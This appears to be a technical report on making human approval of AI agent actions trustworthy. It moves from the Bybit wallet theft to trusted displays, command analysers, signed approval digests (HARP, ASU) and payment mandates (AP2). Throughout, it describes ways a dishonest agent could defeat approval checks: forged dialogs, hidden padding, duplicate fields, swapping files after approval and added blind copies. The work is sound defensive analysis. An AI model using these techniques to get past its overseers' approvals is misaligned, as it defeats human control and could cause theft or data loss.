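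Bybit's signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but NCC Group says they were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code was gone from Safe's site two minutes after the attack, but that investigators found a copy in a Chrome browser's cache. Without that copy, Safe's website would have shown no sign of tampering to anyone who inspected it afterwards.

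The Sygnia report quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* traced the cause to Safe's infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's own "thus far". CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports Safe's statement that the attackers had used a compromised machine to submit a disguised malicious transaction. Bybit and Safe each had an interest in finding the fault elsewhere, so their agreement makes the account of whose interface failed fairly solid.

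The signatures were valid. A Safe transaction names a destination address, an amount, some data and an operation. The operation is normally a plain call, coded 0, but it can also be a delegate call, coded 1, which runs another contract's code with full power over the wallet's settings. The Bybit transaction was a delegate call to a contract that the attackers had prepared, and that contract replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. They could then empty the wallet without any more signatures. A rule like dynamic linking, applied literally, would have shown the signers the transaction's amount, which was zero, and an unfamiliar address.

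The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing key and have their own screen and button. The forensic findings concern Safe's servers and website and don't establish what each device displayed. When a hardware wallet can't interpret a transaction, it shows digests of it, and the user has to approve a string of characters, which wallet users call blind signing. Any digests shown to the signers would have been correct, because the device computes or receives them for the transaction it is about to sign, but nobody can tell from a digest whether the transaction is a takeover or a transfer.

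A more capable device can list the fields, which could have let careful signers notice the strange destination and an operation of 1 where a transfer should have 0. But the device still couldn't have shown them that they were about to lose the wallet, because the message they signed contained only the address of the attackers' contract. The code that did the damage was on the blockchain.

Requiring three signatures gave very little protection here, because every signer relied on the same website's description of the transaction. A signer who checked the transaction with different software could have stopped the theft by refusing to sign, if the others couldn't reach three signatures without that person.

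### Separate screens, readable transactions and recomputed digests

The oldest remedy is to show the transaction on a device that the computer can't control. In a thesis on online banking, Johnson judged existing defences inadequate and proposed a small security device that would give the bank a trusted path to its customer. Cronto, a commercial system that Alzomai and colleagues describe, uses a phone for the same purpose. The bank encodes the payment details in an encrypted picture, the customer photographs it on the computer's screen, and the phone displays the details and a code to type in. The computer can block the picture, but without the key it can't produce a convincing one for a different payment.

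Weng (2026) treats trusted displays as an established solution in banking and hardware wallets, where the details reach the screen without passing through software that an attacker can alter. Weng also notes that this guarantees a faithful display but not that the person understands it. After the Bybit theft, that limitation looks at least as important as the guarantee.

Readable transaction formats try to help users understand what they are approving. The EIP-712 standard lets an Ethereum application send named fields, such as "to" and "value", to a wallet, where older methods sent an opaque string. Safe uses this standard. But a field that reads "operation: 1" means little to someone who doesn't know the code, so in 2024 the hardware-wallet maker Ledger proposed ERC-7730, which adds a description file for each contract. The wallet uses the file to turn the raw fields into a sentence that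 states the amount, currency and recipient of a transfer.

This moves some of the trust to whoever writes the description. A false file would make even an uncompromised device show a false screen, so the wallet needs a reliable way to check where the file came from. An attacker's new contract would have no approved file, and the wallet should warn the user or refuse to sign. A warning won't help much if the user also sees it on every legitimate transaction that lacks a file. Both formats are voluntary, unlike the banks' duties under Article 5, so the protection in 2026 depends on the particular wallet and contract.

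The third remedy works even with a device that shows only digests. The signer first enters the intended transaction into independent software on a second computer. The software computes the digest from the blockchain's identifier, the wallet's address and the transaction's fields, including the destination, amount, data, operation and a sequence number. The signer compares the result with the digest on the hardware wallet and signs only if they match. At Bybit, the two would have differed, because the web page showed a routine transfer while the devices showed the digest of the takeover.

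If the independent software downloads the pending transaction from the wallet provider, it may receive the malicious one, compute its digest and report a match. The signer would then have to catch the attack by reading the fields that the software prints, and would still need to know what "operation: 1" means.

Users also have to compare the whole digest. Many people check only the first and last few characters of a long string. Each character in the usual notation carries 4 bits, so checking four at each end covers only 32 bits. An attacker who can vary a harmless part of the malicious transaction would need about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts to match those eight characters, which one ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 64 characters is infeasible, but comparing them by eye is a harder version of the task that a fifth of Alzomai's users failed.

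Signers can recompute Safe digests with free tools, but doing so depends on their own discipline. The smart contract verifies the signatures and can't check whether anyone compared a digest before signing.

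## How can a person be shown what an AI agent will really do?

The signers at Bybit were approving a fixed message with a known list of fields. A person who approves an AI agent's action often has nothing so definite to check. Weng identifies two differences. First, the suspect part with a hardware wallet is the computer that passes the transaction along, whereas with an agent it is the part that writes the description the approver reads. Second, most people can understand a payment order once a device has set out its fields, but an agent's action may reach the operating system as an instruction to start a program or write to a file. Software then has to work out what the instruction would do before anyone can sensibly approve it.

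Researchers have shown that an attacker who controls an agent can falsify the approval dialogs it writes. According to Weng, the vendors who received these findings classed the problem as outside their threat models. Descriptions from an agent that nobody has attacked are usually better. *Approval Laundering*, a working draft by Wang (2026; not the Wang who wrote the product survey), reports that when Claude Code was tested on a harmless task, its description mentioned the relevant file in 18 of 20 runs. An automated word match produced that count, so it doesn't show whether a reader would have understood the command. People also have little reason to check descriptions that are usually right.

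### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the idea of "what you see is what you sign" to agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. A system built around Weng's mediator has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes what the approver sees from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
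2. Faithfulness: the display includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the command is disguised. These facts include where the action sends data, whether it runs code from the network, reads passwords or keys, deletes anything irreversibly or gains higher privileges, and whether it writes outside the agent's workspace.
3. Trusted path: the agent cannot draw on the channel that displays the action, cover it or answer it.
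4. Binding to execution: approval of one action cannot release a different one.

A prompt that shows only a command's raw text could meet the first condition but fail the second, because the person may not understand the text.

No analyser can meet the second condition for every action. Weng's main example of an action that defeats analysis is running an opaque compiled program. Weng therefore defines a failure, called a silent approval bypass, that a real system could aim to avoid. It occurs when a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor flagged the action as high-risk or uninspectable. An action is uninspectable if the analyser could not establish what it would do.

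The weaker guarantee, which Weng calls analyser-relative, keeps conditions 1, 3 and 4. For condition 2, the mediator must display every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract, and mark any action that the analyser cannot classify as uninspectable or high-risk. The target is zero silent approval bypasses.

An analyser could hit that target by marking every action uninspectable. Nothing would get through silently, but the approver would learn nothing from it. A count of bypasses therefore means little without a count of uninspectable actions, and Weng measured both.

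### One command, from interception to decision

In Weng's worked example, an agent describes its next step as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The actual command contains encoded text that, once decoded, downloads a script from a website and runs it.

The mediator first intercepts and holds the command before the operating system starts anything. In the full design, network requests, file writes and calls to external tools also go through the mediator.

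The analyser then strips out filler and removes each layer of encoding. Here there is one layer. The most important fact is that the command will run code from the network, and the analyser can establish this without the script itself.

The approver first sees the warning "EXECUTES CODE FETCHED FROM NETWORK", followed by the website's address and a note that the analyser removed one layer of encoding. The original command and its decoded form appear below this. The agent's sentence about editor settings may appear only as text labelled untrusted.

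The approver's answer returns over the trusted path. If it is yes, the mediator records a digest of the exact command and releases no other command under that approval. The approver still doesn't know what the script does, and the website could serve a different script each time, so it is sensible to refuse without a good reason to trust the site.

The design prompts the approver only when the analyser finds a dangerous fact or cannot inspect the action, so many actions would never reach the approver. If a command runs a local script, the analyser reads the script and passes it only if the script stays within a limited set of operations. The analyser also tracks where files come from during a session. When the agent writes a script, the analyser checks it and reuses the result when the script runs. A file from the network counts as network code even if the agent runs it much later. A program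 that the agent builds on the machine counts as inspectable, although the build may have pulled in other people's code. Weng concedes that the analyser doesn't examine everything that goes into the build.

### Results on abusive and ordinary commands

Weng tested the analyser on two public collections compiled by others. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain higher privileges. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands covering 478 programs. The other collection, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use, and Weng took 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools from it. The test recorded only how the analyser classified each command and involved no human participants. A "silent pass" is an abusive command that the analyser classes as harmless, so it would run without a prompt.

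| Analyser's result | Documented abuses (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a specific danger | 30.5% | about 9% |
| Prompt because uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompted for 95.9% of ordinary commands, a larger share than the 90.0% of abuses it detected, so a prompt alone is no sign of danger. The specific warnings are more informative, since they were more than three times as common among abuses as among ordinary commands. Some ordinary commands, such as those that delete files or overwrite disks, also deserved a warning.

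The figure for ordinary commands probably overstates how often a real agent would trigger a prompt. The tldr-pages collection includes thousands of tools that most people rarely use, and their examples count as much as those of tools that agents run all day. A list of a few dozen common tools could cover much of an agent's daily work but only a small part of the collection.

Of the 133 silent passes that make up the 10.0%, 85 wrote to temporary directories, which the analyser didn't count as outside the workspace. Another 19 wrote files inside the workspace that would become dangerous only if a later command used them, which is when the analyser is supposed to catch them. Eight were basic operations such as creating a directory. The remaining 21 are more worrying, because they used features of otherwise harmless tools, such as text editors, to do something the analyser had no rule for.

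An earlier version of the analyser silently passed 15.0% of the same abuses. Weng then added a check for writes outside the workspace and broadened two existing checks, which cut this to 10.0%. Weng didn't design the collection of abuses, but the analyser had been through at least one round of improvement measured against it, so it might do somewhat worse on abuses that nobody has catalogued yet.

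On a smaller set of cases that Weng wrote, the prototype let none of the 22 malicious cases pass silently. It explained 17 and marked the other five uninspectable, and it raised no false alarms on ten harmless workflows. This result counts for much less, because Weng also wrote the analyser and would tend to include tricks that it already handled. Weng gives good evidence for this suspicion by reporting that an earlier version also had no silent passes on its own test set, yet let through common abuses of trusted tools.

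### Why a list of trusted tools produces both figures

Both main results depend on the analyser's trust list, which names the tools whose commands may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing dangerous in them. Every command that passed silently in the GTFOBins test used a tool on this list. In the other test, most of the commands labelled uninspectable got that label only because their tool wasn't on the list.

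Adding a text editor to the list would save the user from approving each routine edit, but it would also let through any abuse of the editor that the analyser fails to recognise. Better rules can reduce both approval prompts and missed abuse, as the fall from 15.0% to 10.0% suggests, but Weng argues that a mediator that examines only the action at the boundary cannot avoid this trade-off.

Too many prompts are a security problem because people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate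 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers could read the dangerous command, so an accurate display was not enough to protect them. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing these prompts, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't explain why the refusal rate fell. Part of the fall could reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were also those who clicked through fastest.

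Users also create their own trust lists. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share that allows any shell command at 5%, and says another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice the two differ little. A product that ships with a carefully limited trust list could lose most of the benefit once its users tire of the prompts and add their own rules.

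A sandbox partly solves this problem because it limits what a command can affect, regardless of the command's text. Wang and colleagues list Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code among the products that prompt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. The user still needs an accurate description of any such action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability.

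Auto mode reduces the number of prompts by having a classifier model, instead of a person, review most actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It may well be safer for routine coding, but an action that only a model has reviewed doesn't have human authorisation.

### What Weng assumed and did not build

Weng's results assume complete mediation and a trusted path, neither of which the prototype provides. They therefore show only how well the analyser describes the commands it receives, and a complete system could perform worse. Complete mediation would require the operating system to confine the agent so that it could not bypass the mediator.

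Weng tested with a program that imitates a dishonest agent, not with a commercial agent. The analyser averaged 0.056 milliseconds per command, but this excludes interception and the trusted display, which Weng expects to cause most of the delay in a finished system.

### Why named arguments are easier to show

A shell command is hard to describe partly because its effect depends on more than its text. In one of Wang's experiments, Claude Code ran a pre-approved command to save changes to a project. In 9 of 20 runs, the command also saved an unrelated edit, because the project's settings made the version-control tool first carry out another step that wasn't in the command. Wang had planted the setting, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens, but developers commonly use settings of this kind. An analyser that reads only the command and the files it names would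 miss the extra step. The computer's settings also determine which program a familiar name refers to, so the same text can start different programs on different machines.

A typed tool call gives the mediator each detail of the Northfield payment in its own named field, which trusted code can copy to the screen without guessing what it means. In ASU, the gateway design of Kodathala and colleagues, each tool declares a closed schema, a fixed list of the arguments it accepts and their types. The gateway refuses a call with any other argument, and allows at most one amount and one currency per call.

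ASU also has rules for the approval card. The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call, so a second recipient cannot go unnoticed in a minor field. Text values appear in quotation marks, which distinguishes the word "true" from a setting with the value true. The card replaces invisible characters with visible markers and shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them. Argument names that the agent chose go in a separate section so that users don't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The agent's labelled explanation stays closed until the user opens it.

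These rules don't make an account number meaningful to someone who doesn't know it. ASU can warn that the firm has never paid this account, which would help the bookkeeper with a forged Northfield invoice. But a first payment to a genuine new supplier would produce the same warning, so the bookkeeper would still need to confirm the number with the supplier.

The advantage also disappears if one of the named arguments is itself a command. A tool called "run command" with a single text field has a typed argument, but the text could contain anything that Weng's analyser handles poorly. ASU stores a shell command as a list of separate arguments and flags any command that passes code directly to an interpreter. The flag warns the user but doesn't explain what the code does. If a tool has no schema, ASU always asks for approval and notes the missing schema on the card. Someone therefore has to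 write and maintain a schema for every tool, and until they do, users get about as many prompts as they would for Weng's unlisted tools.

Agents that operate websites fall between these cases. The agent's call may be only "click button 7", which is clear but doesn't show what the click will do. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that recovers the missing details. Before the agent submits anything, trusted code reads the form behind the button and finds the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. It ignores the button's label because whoever wrote the page chose it. The browser then shows the details in its own frame, which a web page cannot alter. This provides a working version of the trusted path that Weng assumed, as long as the browser and operating system are sound.

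The browser asks the user to confirm only actions that commit to something, such as submitting a form or sending a message. In tests it asked for 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, far fewer than prompting for nearly every command would require. The tests simulated the approver with a program that refused everything the card marked as high-risk, so they don't show how real people would respond to the card. The browser identifies recipients partly by common field names such as "payee" and "iban", so the card could leave out the recipient on a form with less familiar names.

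Even accurate cards for each action may not show the actions' combined effect. A firm might let its agent read the payroll file and email its supplier Northfield, but forbid it to send payroll data to suppliers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking where data came from across earlier steps and using a review screen to show the approver what the pending action would do in combination with those steps. For the email to Northfield, the screen would show that the attachment contains payroll data. In a small user study, people who used this screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than people who had the same evidence as a log, although the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

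## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

An accurate screen protects the firm only if the payment the bookkeeper reads is the one the executor makes. A signed digest can tie the two together, provided the same payment order always produces the same bytes and nobody can use the approval twice.

### From the invoice to a signature

The designer must first decide what the approval covers. For the Northfield payment, the effect descriptor would hold the tool, the payee's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the reference.

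SHA-256 works on bytes, and software can write the same descriptor in many ways. In JSON, the text format that most agents use for tool calls, changing the order of the fields or adding a space leaves the meaning alone but changes the digest. Canonicalisation removes these choices. HARP requires UTF-8 encoding, field names in sorted order, and no spaces between fields or newline at the end. With the amount in pence, the order becomes:

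```
{"amount":420000,"currency":"GBP","payee":"Northfield Paper","payeeAccount":"40518822","reference":"1187","tool":"pay"}
```

Call the digest of this line h1. If the agent then swaps in the stranger's account number but keeps Northfield's name, the line becomes:

```
{"amount":420000,"currency":"GBP","payee":"Northfield Paper","payeeAccount":"73096154","reference":"1187","tool":"pay"}
```

Its digest, h2, differs from h1, so an approval of h1 doesn't fit the new order.

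A signature on h1 alone would never expire, so the bookkeeper's phone signs a second record, which HARP calls a decision. It contains h1, the answer (allow or deny), an identifier for the request, an expiry time, a nonce and a scope, which states how the enforcer may use the approval. The signature covers all these fields, so a relay can't extend the expiry time or turn "deny" into "allow". *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a similar list and adds a reference to the applicable policy, which could help an auditor work out later which rules were in force.

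### The five checks in HARP-CORE

Version 0.2 of HARP-CORE, the central part of the HARP drafts, calls the effect descriptor an artifact and defines five types: plans, tasks, code changes, commands, and checkpoints such as a deployment. The types reflect HARP's origin in coding tools, and the Northfield payment would probably have to be sent as a command. The enforcer computes the digest over every field in the artifact, including optional ones, except the digest field itself.

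When a decision arrives, the enforcer applies five rules and must refuse the payment if any of them fails.

| Rule | What the enforcer checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The approver's key signed this exact decision | A relay forges an approval or edits a genuine one |
| Expiry | The decision has not expired | The agent holds the approval back and uses it next month |
| Digest | The digest in the decision equals the one the enforcer computed | The agent swaps in the stranger's account number (substitution) |
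| Replay | The enforcer has not already accepted this decision | The agent submits the approval again for a second £4,200 |
| Scope | The use fits the scope that the approver signed | The agent uses an approval from one session in another |

A genuine refusal would pass all five rules, because the phone signs refusals in the same way as approvals. HARP's state machine, a fixed set of stages for each request, prevents a payment after a refusal. A request is created and then awaits a decision, until it is approved, denied or expires. An approved request is then executed, or expires if the decision runs out first. The enforcer may execute a request only from the approved stage, so software that implemented the five rules without the state machine could make a payment after a refusal.

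The expiry rule depends on the enforcer's clock. HARP recommends tolerating a 60-second difference between devices' clocks. An attacker who could set the enforcer's clock back could make an expired approval valid again, and HARP's guidance suggests using, where possible, clocks that only move forward.

To apply the replay rule, the enforcer keeps a cache of the approvals it has accepted, pairing each request identifier with its digest and each nonce with its signing key. It must hold each entry for at least the clock tolerance after the decision expires, and HARP recommends ten minutes or more even for approvals that expire sooner. The cache has to survive a restart, because otherwise an attacker could crash the enforcer and submit the approval again. Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in several agent frameworks, which executed an approved action twice after somebody restored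 an earlier saved state.

HARP-CORE doesn't specify when the enforcer should make the cache entry that records an approval as used. If the enforcer pays first and crashes before making the entry, the firm may pay twice. If it makes the entry first and crashes before paying, Northfield gets nothing until the bookkeeper approves again. ASU marks the approval as used before it executes the order. This is the better choice for money because it guarantees at most one payment, though a crash can still mean that no payment is made.

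HARP offers three scopes:

- "Once" permits a single use for one request and digest.
- "Timebox" permits execution of the same artifact until the decision expires, but the enforcer must still prevent repeated use unless its policy explicitly allows it.
- "Session" limits the approval to one session, which the signed data must identify. If the session identifier is missing, the enforcer must refuse.

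All three stay tied to the digest, so none of them lets the agent change the payee. "Once" suits the invoice, while "timebox" might suit a developer whose agent runs the same test command all afternoon. However, the draft doesn't explain how repeated use would work, so two programmers could reasonably implement "timebox" in different ways. The draft's state machine has no route from executed back to approved, and the replay cache would already contain the first use.

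### What the digest can't tell anyone about the screen

HARP's claim that the digest counters a deceptive screen is only partly right, because a phone can show the wrong order for two reasons.

The phone may receive the wrong data. Suppose the enforcer holds the stranger's order, with digest h2, and sends it to the phone through a malicious relay. The relay puts Northfield's account number back into the text but leaves h2 in the digest field. The phone can detect the mismatch by computing the digest of the text it received, which is h1. If it instead displays Northfield, copies h2 into the decision and signs it, the enforcer's five checks all pass and the stranger gets the money. HARP-CORE lists these checks for the enforcer but no equivalent requirement for the phone to recompute the digest. Encryption between the enforcer and the phone would keep the relay from altering the text, but HARP-CORE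 only recommends it.

The phone may also receive the right data and display it badly. Kodathala and colleagues built an example in which the agent put 3,000 blank Braille characters before a command that downloads and runs a script. An approval screen that showed only the beginning of that text would look harmless. The digest covers the blanks and the command, so the approver would produce a valid signature for a command that was never visible on the screen. Recomputing the digest doesn't prevent this, because it covers the bytes and not how the app displays them. HARP leaves the display to the app's developer.

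Passkeys have the same gap. When someone logs in with one, the website sends a challenge, usually a random value, and the phone signs data that includes the challenge and the site's address. ASU uses the challenge to approve actions with ordinary phones. Its gateway builds a canonical record containing the order's digest, the approval's identifier, a nonce and the digest of any standing permission. It sends the record's digest as the challenge, so the passkey's signature commits to one payment.

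The record keeps each value in a named field to show where one value ends and the next begins. If the gateway joined the values together without fields, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same bytes as identifier 123 with nonce 45, and one signature could be valid for both approvals.

As with any passkey, the phone doesn't display what it signs, so a malicious page could show Northfield while sending the phone the challenge for the stranger's order. The signature covers the site's address, so a lookalike site can't obtain a usable one. This would not have protected Bybit's signers, because they were on the genuine site.

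### When canonicalisation goes wrong

If two programs turn the same order into different bytes, the digests differ and the enforcer refuses a payment that the bookkeeper approved. This is inconvenient but safe. The dangerous failures occur when two different orders produce the same bytes, or when two programs read the same bytes differently.

Decimal numbers often cause the safe kind. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes an approval design similar to ASU's, writes decimals the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. HARP discourages decimals and suggests writing them as text. Counting money in whole pence also avoids the problem.

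Letters such as "ß" and "ü" can cause it too. Trusted Shops' *Test Vectors*, a set of worked examples for another signing protocol, requires the "ß" in "Straße" to appear as the letter itself. Some JSON software writes an escape code instead, which is also valid JSON. HARP leaves this choice to "the JSON serializer", so two implementations could encode the supplier name "Müller" differently. To catch such differences, HARP requires every implementation to match its official examples byte for byte, but those examples can't cover every possible order.

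HARP also permits software written for RFC 8785, a published standard for canonical JSON, provided it produces the same bytes as HARP's own rules for all inputs. Strictly, such software doesn't meet this condition, because HARP and RFC 8785 sort certain rare characters in field names, such as emoji, differently. This should seldom matter, because few payment orders will have such characters in their field names.

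Large whole numbers can cause the dangerous kind of error, in which two different orders share a digest. Many programs store JSON numbers in a format that is exact only up to about 9 quadrillion (2⁵³), so 9007199254740993 can become 9007199254740992. If an order stored a 16-digit account identifier as a number, an approval for one account could also fit another. Account numbers should therefore be stored as text, as in the example above.

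An agent could also write the field "payeeAccount" twice in one tool call, first with Northfield's number and then with the stranger's. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. An enforcer that keeps the first will display and hash Northfield's number, but if it then forwards the agent's original text to a payment service that keeps the last, the money goes to the stranger. HARP-CORE's formatting rules don't mention repeated field names.

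ASU avoids this mismatch because the gateway stores the canonical order, gives the agent only an identifier, and executes the stored copy after approval. If the agent resends arguments with a different digest, the gateway refuses to execute anything.

Executing the stored copy also matters because ASU simplifies arguments before hashing them, for example by reducing a web address to its scheme, host, port and path. Taken literally, this drops anything after a question mark, where requests often carry data to a website. Two different requests could then have the same digest, which is safe only if the gateway also sends the shortened address.

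### Missing arguments and targets that change

Even perfect canonicalisation protects only what the descriptor contains. If the firm's payment service accepts an optional field for the account to debit, and the descriptor omits that field, the agent could obtain a valid approval and then add the payroll account without changing the digest. Kodathala and colleagues constructed a case in which a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker. If the descriptor had no blind-copy field, the emails with and without the blind copy would have the same digest.

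ASU's closed schemas reject unknown arguments. Including those arguments in the digest instead would tie the approval to their values, but the approval screen or the spending rules might still ignore them. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that sends an amount of 10,000 and a total of −10,000, so that a check that adds them gets zero.

The descriptor should also record the values that the executor will use for anything the agent leaves out. For example, if the order doesn't state a currency, the payment service may use the account's default, which somebody could change after the approval.

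A harder problem arises when an argument only points to data. Suppose the agent puts the month's payments in a file called october.csv and asks the bookkeeper to approve sending it to the bank. The descriptor contains the file's path. After the approval, the agent replaces the file's contents with payments to the stranger. The path is the same, so the descriptor's digest is too, and all five of HARP's rules would pass.

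The agent could get the same result with a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file. Kodathala and colleagues cite a Wiz Research report of deployed products in which an approved action followed a link to a different location from the one shown in the dialog. If the executor runs on the gateway's machine, ASU follows links before it computes the digest. This identifies the real file, but the file's contents can still change.

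To tie the approval to the file's contents, the descriptor needs a digest of the file as well as its path. The executor must then use the same bytes it checked, for instance by making a private copy before the check. If it checks the file and then reopens it to send, the agent can change the file in between. The same reasoning applies to a web address, a supplier number that points to bank details in a database, and a smart contract address like the one in the Bybit transaction.

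Some values can't be fixed in advance. The bookkeeper might want the agent to pay whatever Northfield charges for next month's paper, which nobody knows yet. The approval then has to set limits on a future order.

### Approving a payment before its details exist

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, provides approvals of this kind for shopping agents. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's standardisation will continue at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that helped develop passkeys.

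AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each approval into two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment for it. The merchant first signs a checkout listing the goods and price. Both mandates contain that checkout's digest, so an agent can't combine the approval for one basket with the payment for another. AP2 could cover the invoice only if Northfield, the supplier, signed a checkout for the paper.

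AP2 requires the merchant's signature on the checkout to include randomness. Otherwise, someone who saw only the digest could learn what the customer bought by asking the merchant for likely baskets and looking for a match.

A user who is present at the purchase signs a closed mandate, which is tied to that one transaction. If the agent will buy alone later, the user signs an open mandate, which sets limits for the transaction.

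| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | The exact checkout and payment | Limits, plus the agent's public key |
| Left to the agent | Nothing in the signed order | Everything that the limits don't restrict |
| Signature on the final order | User's, or the agent provider's on the user's behalf | Agent's |
| Merchant verifies | Checkout Mandate | Both Checkout Mandates, and that the purchase fits the limits |
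| Credential provider, payment network and payment processor verify | Payment Mandate | Both Payment Mandates, and that the payment fits the limits |

The credential provider in the last row is the company that supplies the card token or other means of payment. AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that a verifier must reject a mandate containing a limit it doesn't recognise. The verifier must also confirm that the final order keeps every value the open mandate fixed.

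AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the payee, the payment method, the amount, the date, the number of payments and the total budget. In its example, the user permits up to $200 to one merchant within an hour, and the agent later signs an order for $199. For Northfield, the bookkeeper might allow three monthly payments of up to £5,000 each and let the agent choose the amount and the day. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but monthly payments need a mandate that lasts for months, and a thief who stole the agent's key could use it for that whole time.

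An open mandate restricts only what it specifies. If the bookkeeper sets a maximum amount but forgets to name Northfield, the Payment Mandate alone would let the agent pay anyone. ASU's standing permissions instead start from an order that the user approved. They can allow changes only to the amount, up to a cap, and to some text of limited length, never to recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses. This looks safer for a firm with regular suppliers, but AP2 also has to serve customers who want an agent to find the merchant for them.

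The units of a limit can be as important as its value. AP2 requires the maximum payment in whole cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. AP2 states no unit for the budget field, and the example there is 1000.00. If one program wrote a £5,000 budget as 500000 pence and another read it as pounds, the agent could spend £500,000 with a valid signature.

AP2 also relies on a "trusted surface", which must be deterministic code with no language model, to show the mandate to the user and obtain consent. In one arrangement, an outside issuer vouches for the surface. In the other, the company that provides the agent runs the surface and signs with its own key, so a mandate "from the user" carries the company's signature. AP2 requires the company to keep that key away from the agent, but a single compromise of the company could still expose both the key and the agent.

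The text on the screen is also suspect, because it may differ from what the user signs. In AP2's example, the purchase of a $150 rabbit, the agent's request contains one object with the text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates to sign. A dishonest agent could name a different merchant in each. AP2's rules require the surface to show the mandate's content, so a careful implementation would build the screen from the mandate or compare the two objects, but the example includes no such check. Kodathala and colleagues point to a similar gap in AP2's sample code, which displays the payee's name but applies the limits to the payee's identifier.

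An open mandate also needs protection against reuse. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* warns that a malicious agent might use one mandate for several purchases. Its main rule is that the agent's language model must not sign a second order until it has a receipt showing that a verifier rejected the first. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* also gives the shopping agent the task of preventing double spending. A malicious agent can ignore both. AP2 allows, but doesn't require, credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping orders, whereas HARP requires its enforcer to keep a replay cache. AP2 does require a running total of spending for mandates with a budget, but this protects the firm only if the agent can't reset the total.

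## Why check approvals in a proxy and not in the executor?

AP2's rule against double spending has a weakness that appears wherever a component checks its own permission. Suppose the firm's payment service pays an order only if the bookkeeper's signature on it is valid. Anyone who takes over the service can remove that check and pay orders without forging a signature.

A valid signature restrains an executor only if the executor checks it or needs something that another component withholds. An executor proxy provides the second kind of restraint. It checks the approval before the executor receives the order, and it withholds whatever the executor needs to carry the order out.

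A proxy can restrain a dishonest executor only if the proxy withholds the power to pay and grants it for one approved order at a time. If the payment service instead has permanent access to the firm's account, the proxy can stop the agent from submitting an unapproved order, but it can't stop the service from making a payment that nobody submitted.

"Executor proxy" is a plain description, and designers use other names. The component is called an enforcer in HARP, a gateway in ASU and a mediator in Weng's design. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a "sovereign execution gate" for AI agents that manage cloud systems.

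### Five places for the check

The table compares five places where a system could check the bookkeeper's approval, assuming the approval itself is sound. A false approval screen can defeat the check in any of these places.

| Where the check runs | What it can withstand | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Planted text that misleads the agent | Control of the agent's program |
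| The executor | Control of the agent and its computer | Control of the executor, or a missing check in its code |
| A proxy on the agent's computer | Control of the agent's program | Control of that computer's operating system |
| A proxy on another host | Control of the agent's whole computer | Control of the proxy's host, or an executor with its own access to the resource |
| The resource itself | Control of the agent, its computer and the executor | Control of the resource's code, or of the people who can change it |

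Agent frameworks usually check approvals in the agent's own process. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found that developers supply the function that requests permission, which runs inside the program it is supposed to restrain. The runtimes record the answer as an unsigned flag in the task's saved state. In two of them, LangGraph and Agno, anyone who can resume a paused task can change its arguments first, and the runtime will run the task with the new ones.

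Stricter wording in a standard doesn't solve this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to their tools, requires the program running the agent to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. But as Ou points out in a blog post, the specification also states that MCP can't enforce this at the protocol level. MCP also has no dedicated message for requesting approval, so a tool server can't tell from the protocol whether anyone approved the call.

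Moving the check to the executor protects it from the agent. Schrock calls such a component a "Verifying Executor", a system of record that verifies the evidence of approval before it acts. The check can then examine the exact action about to be taken, and no later component can alter the order. If the executor is the firm's own bank, which the firm has to trust with its money anyway, it may well be the best place for the check. The argument is much weaker for a recently downloaded tool server. A firm with twenty tools would also depend on twenty programmers to write the check correctly.

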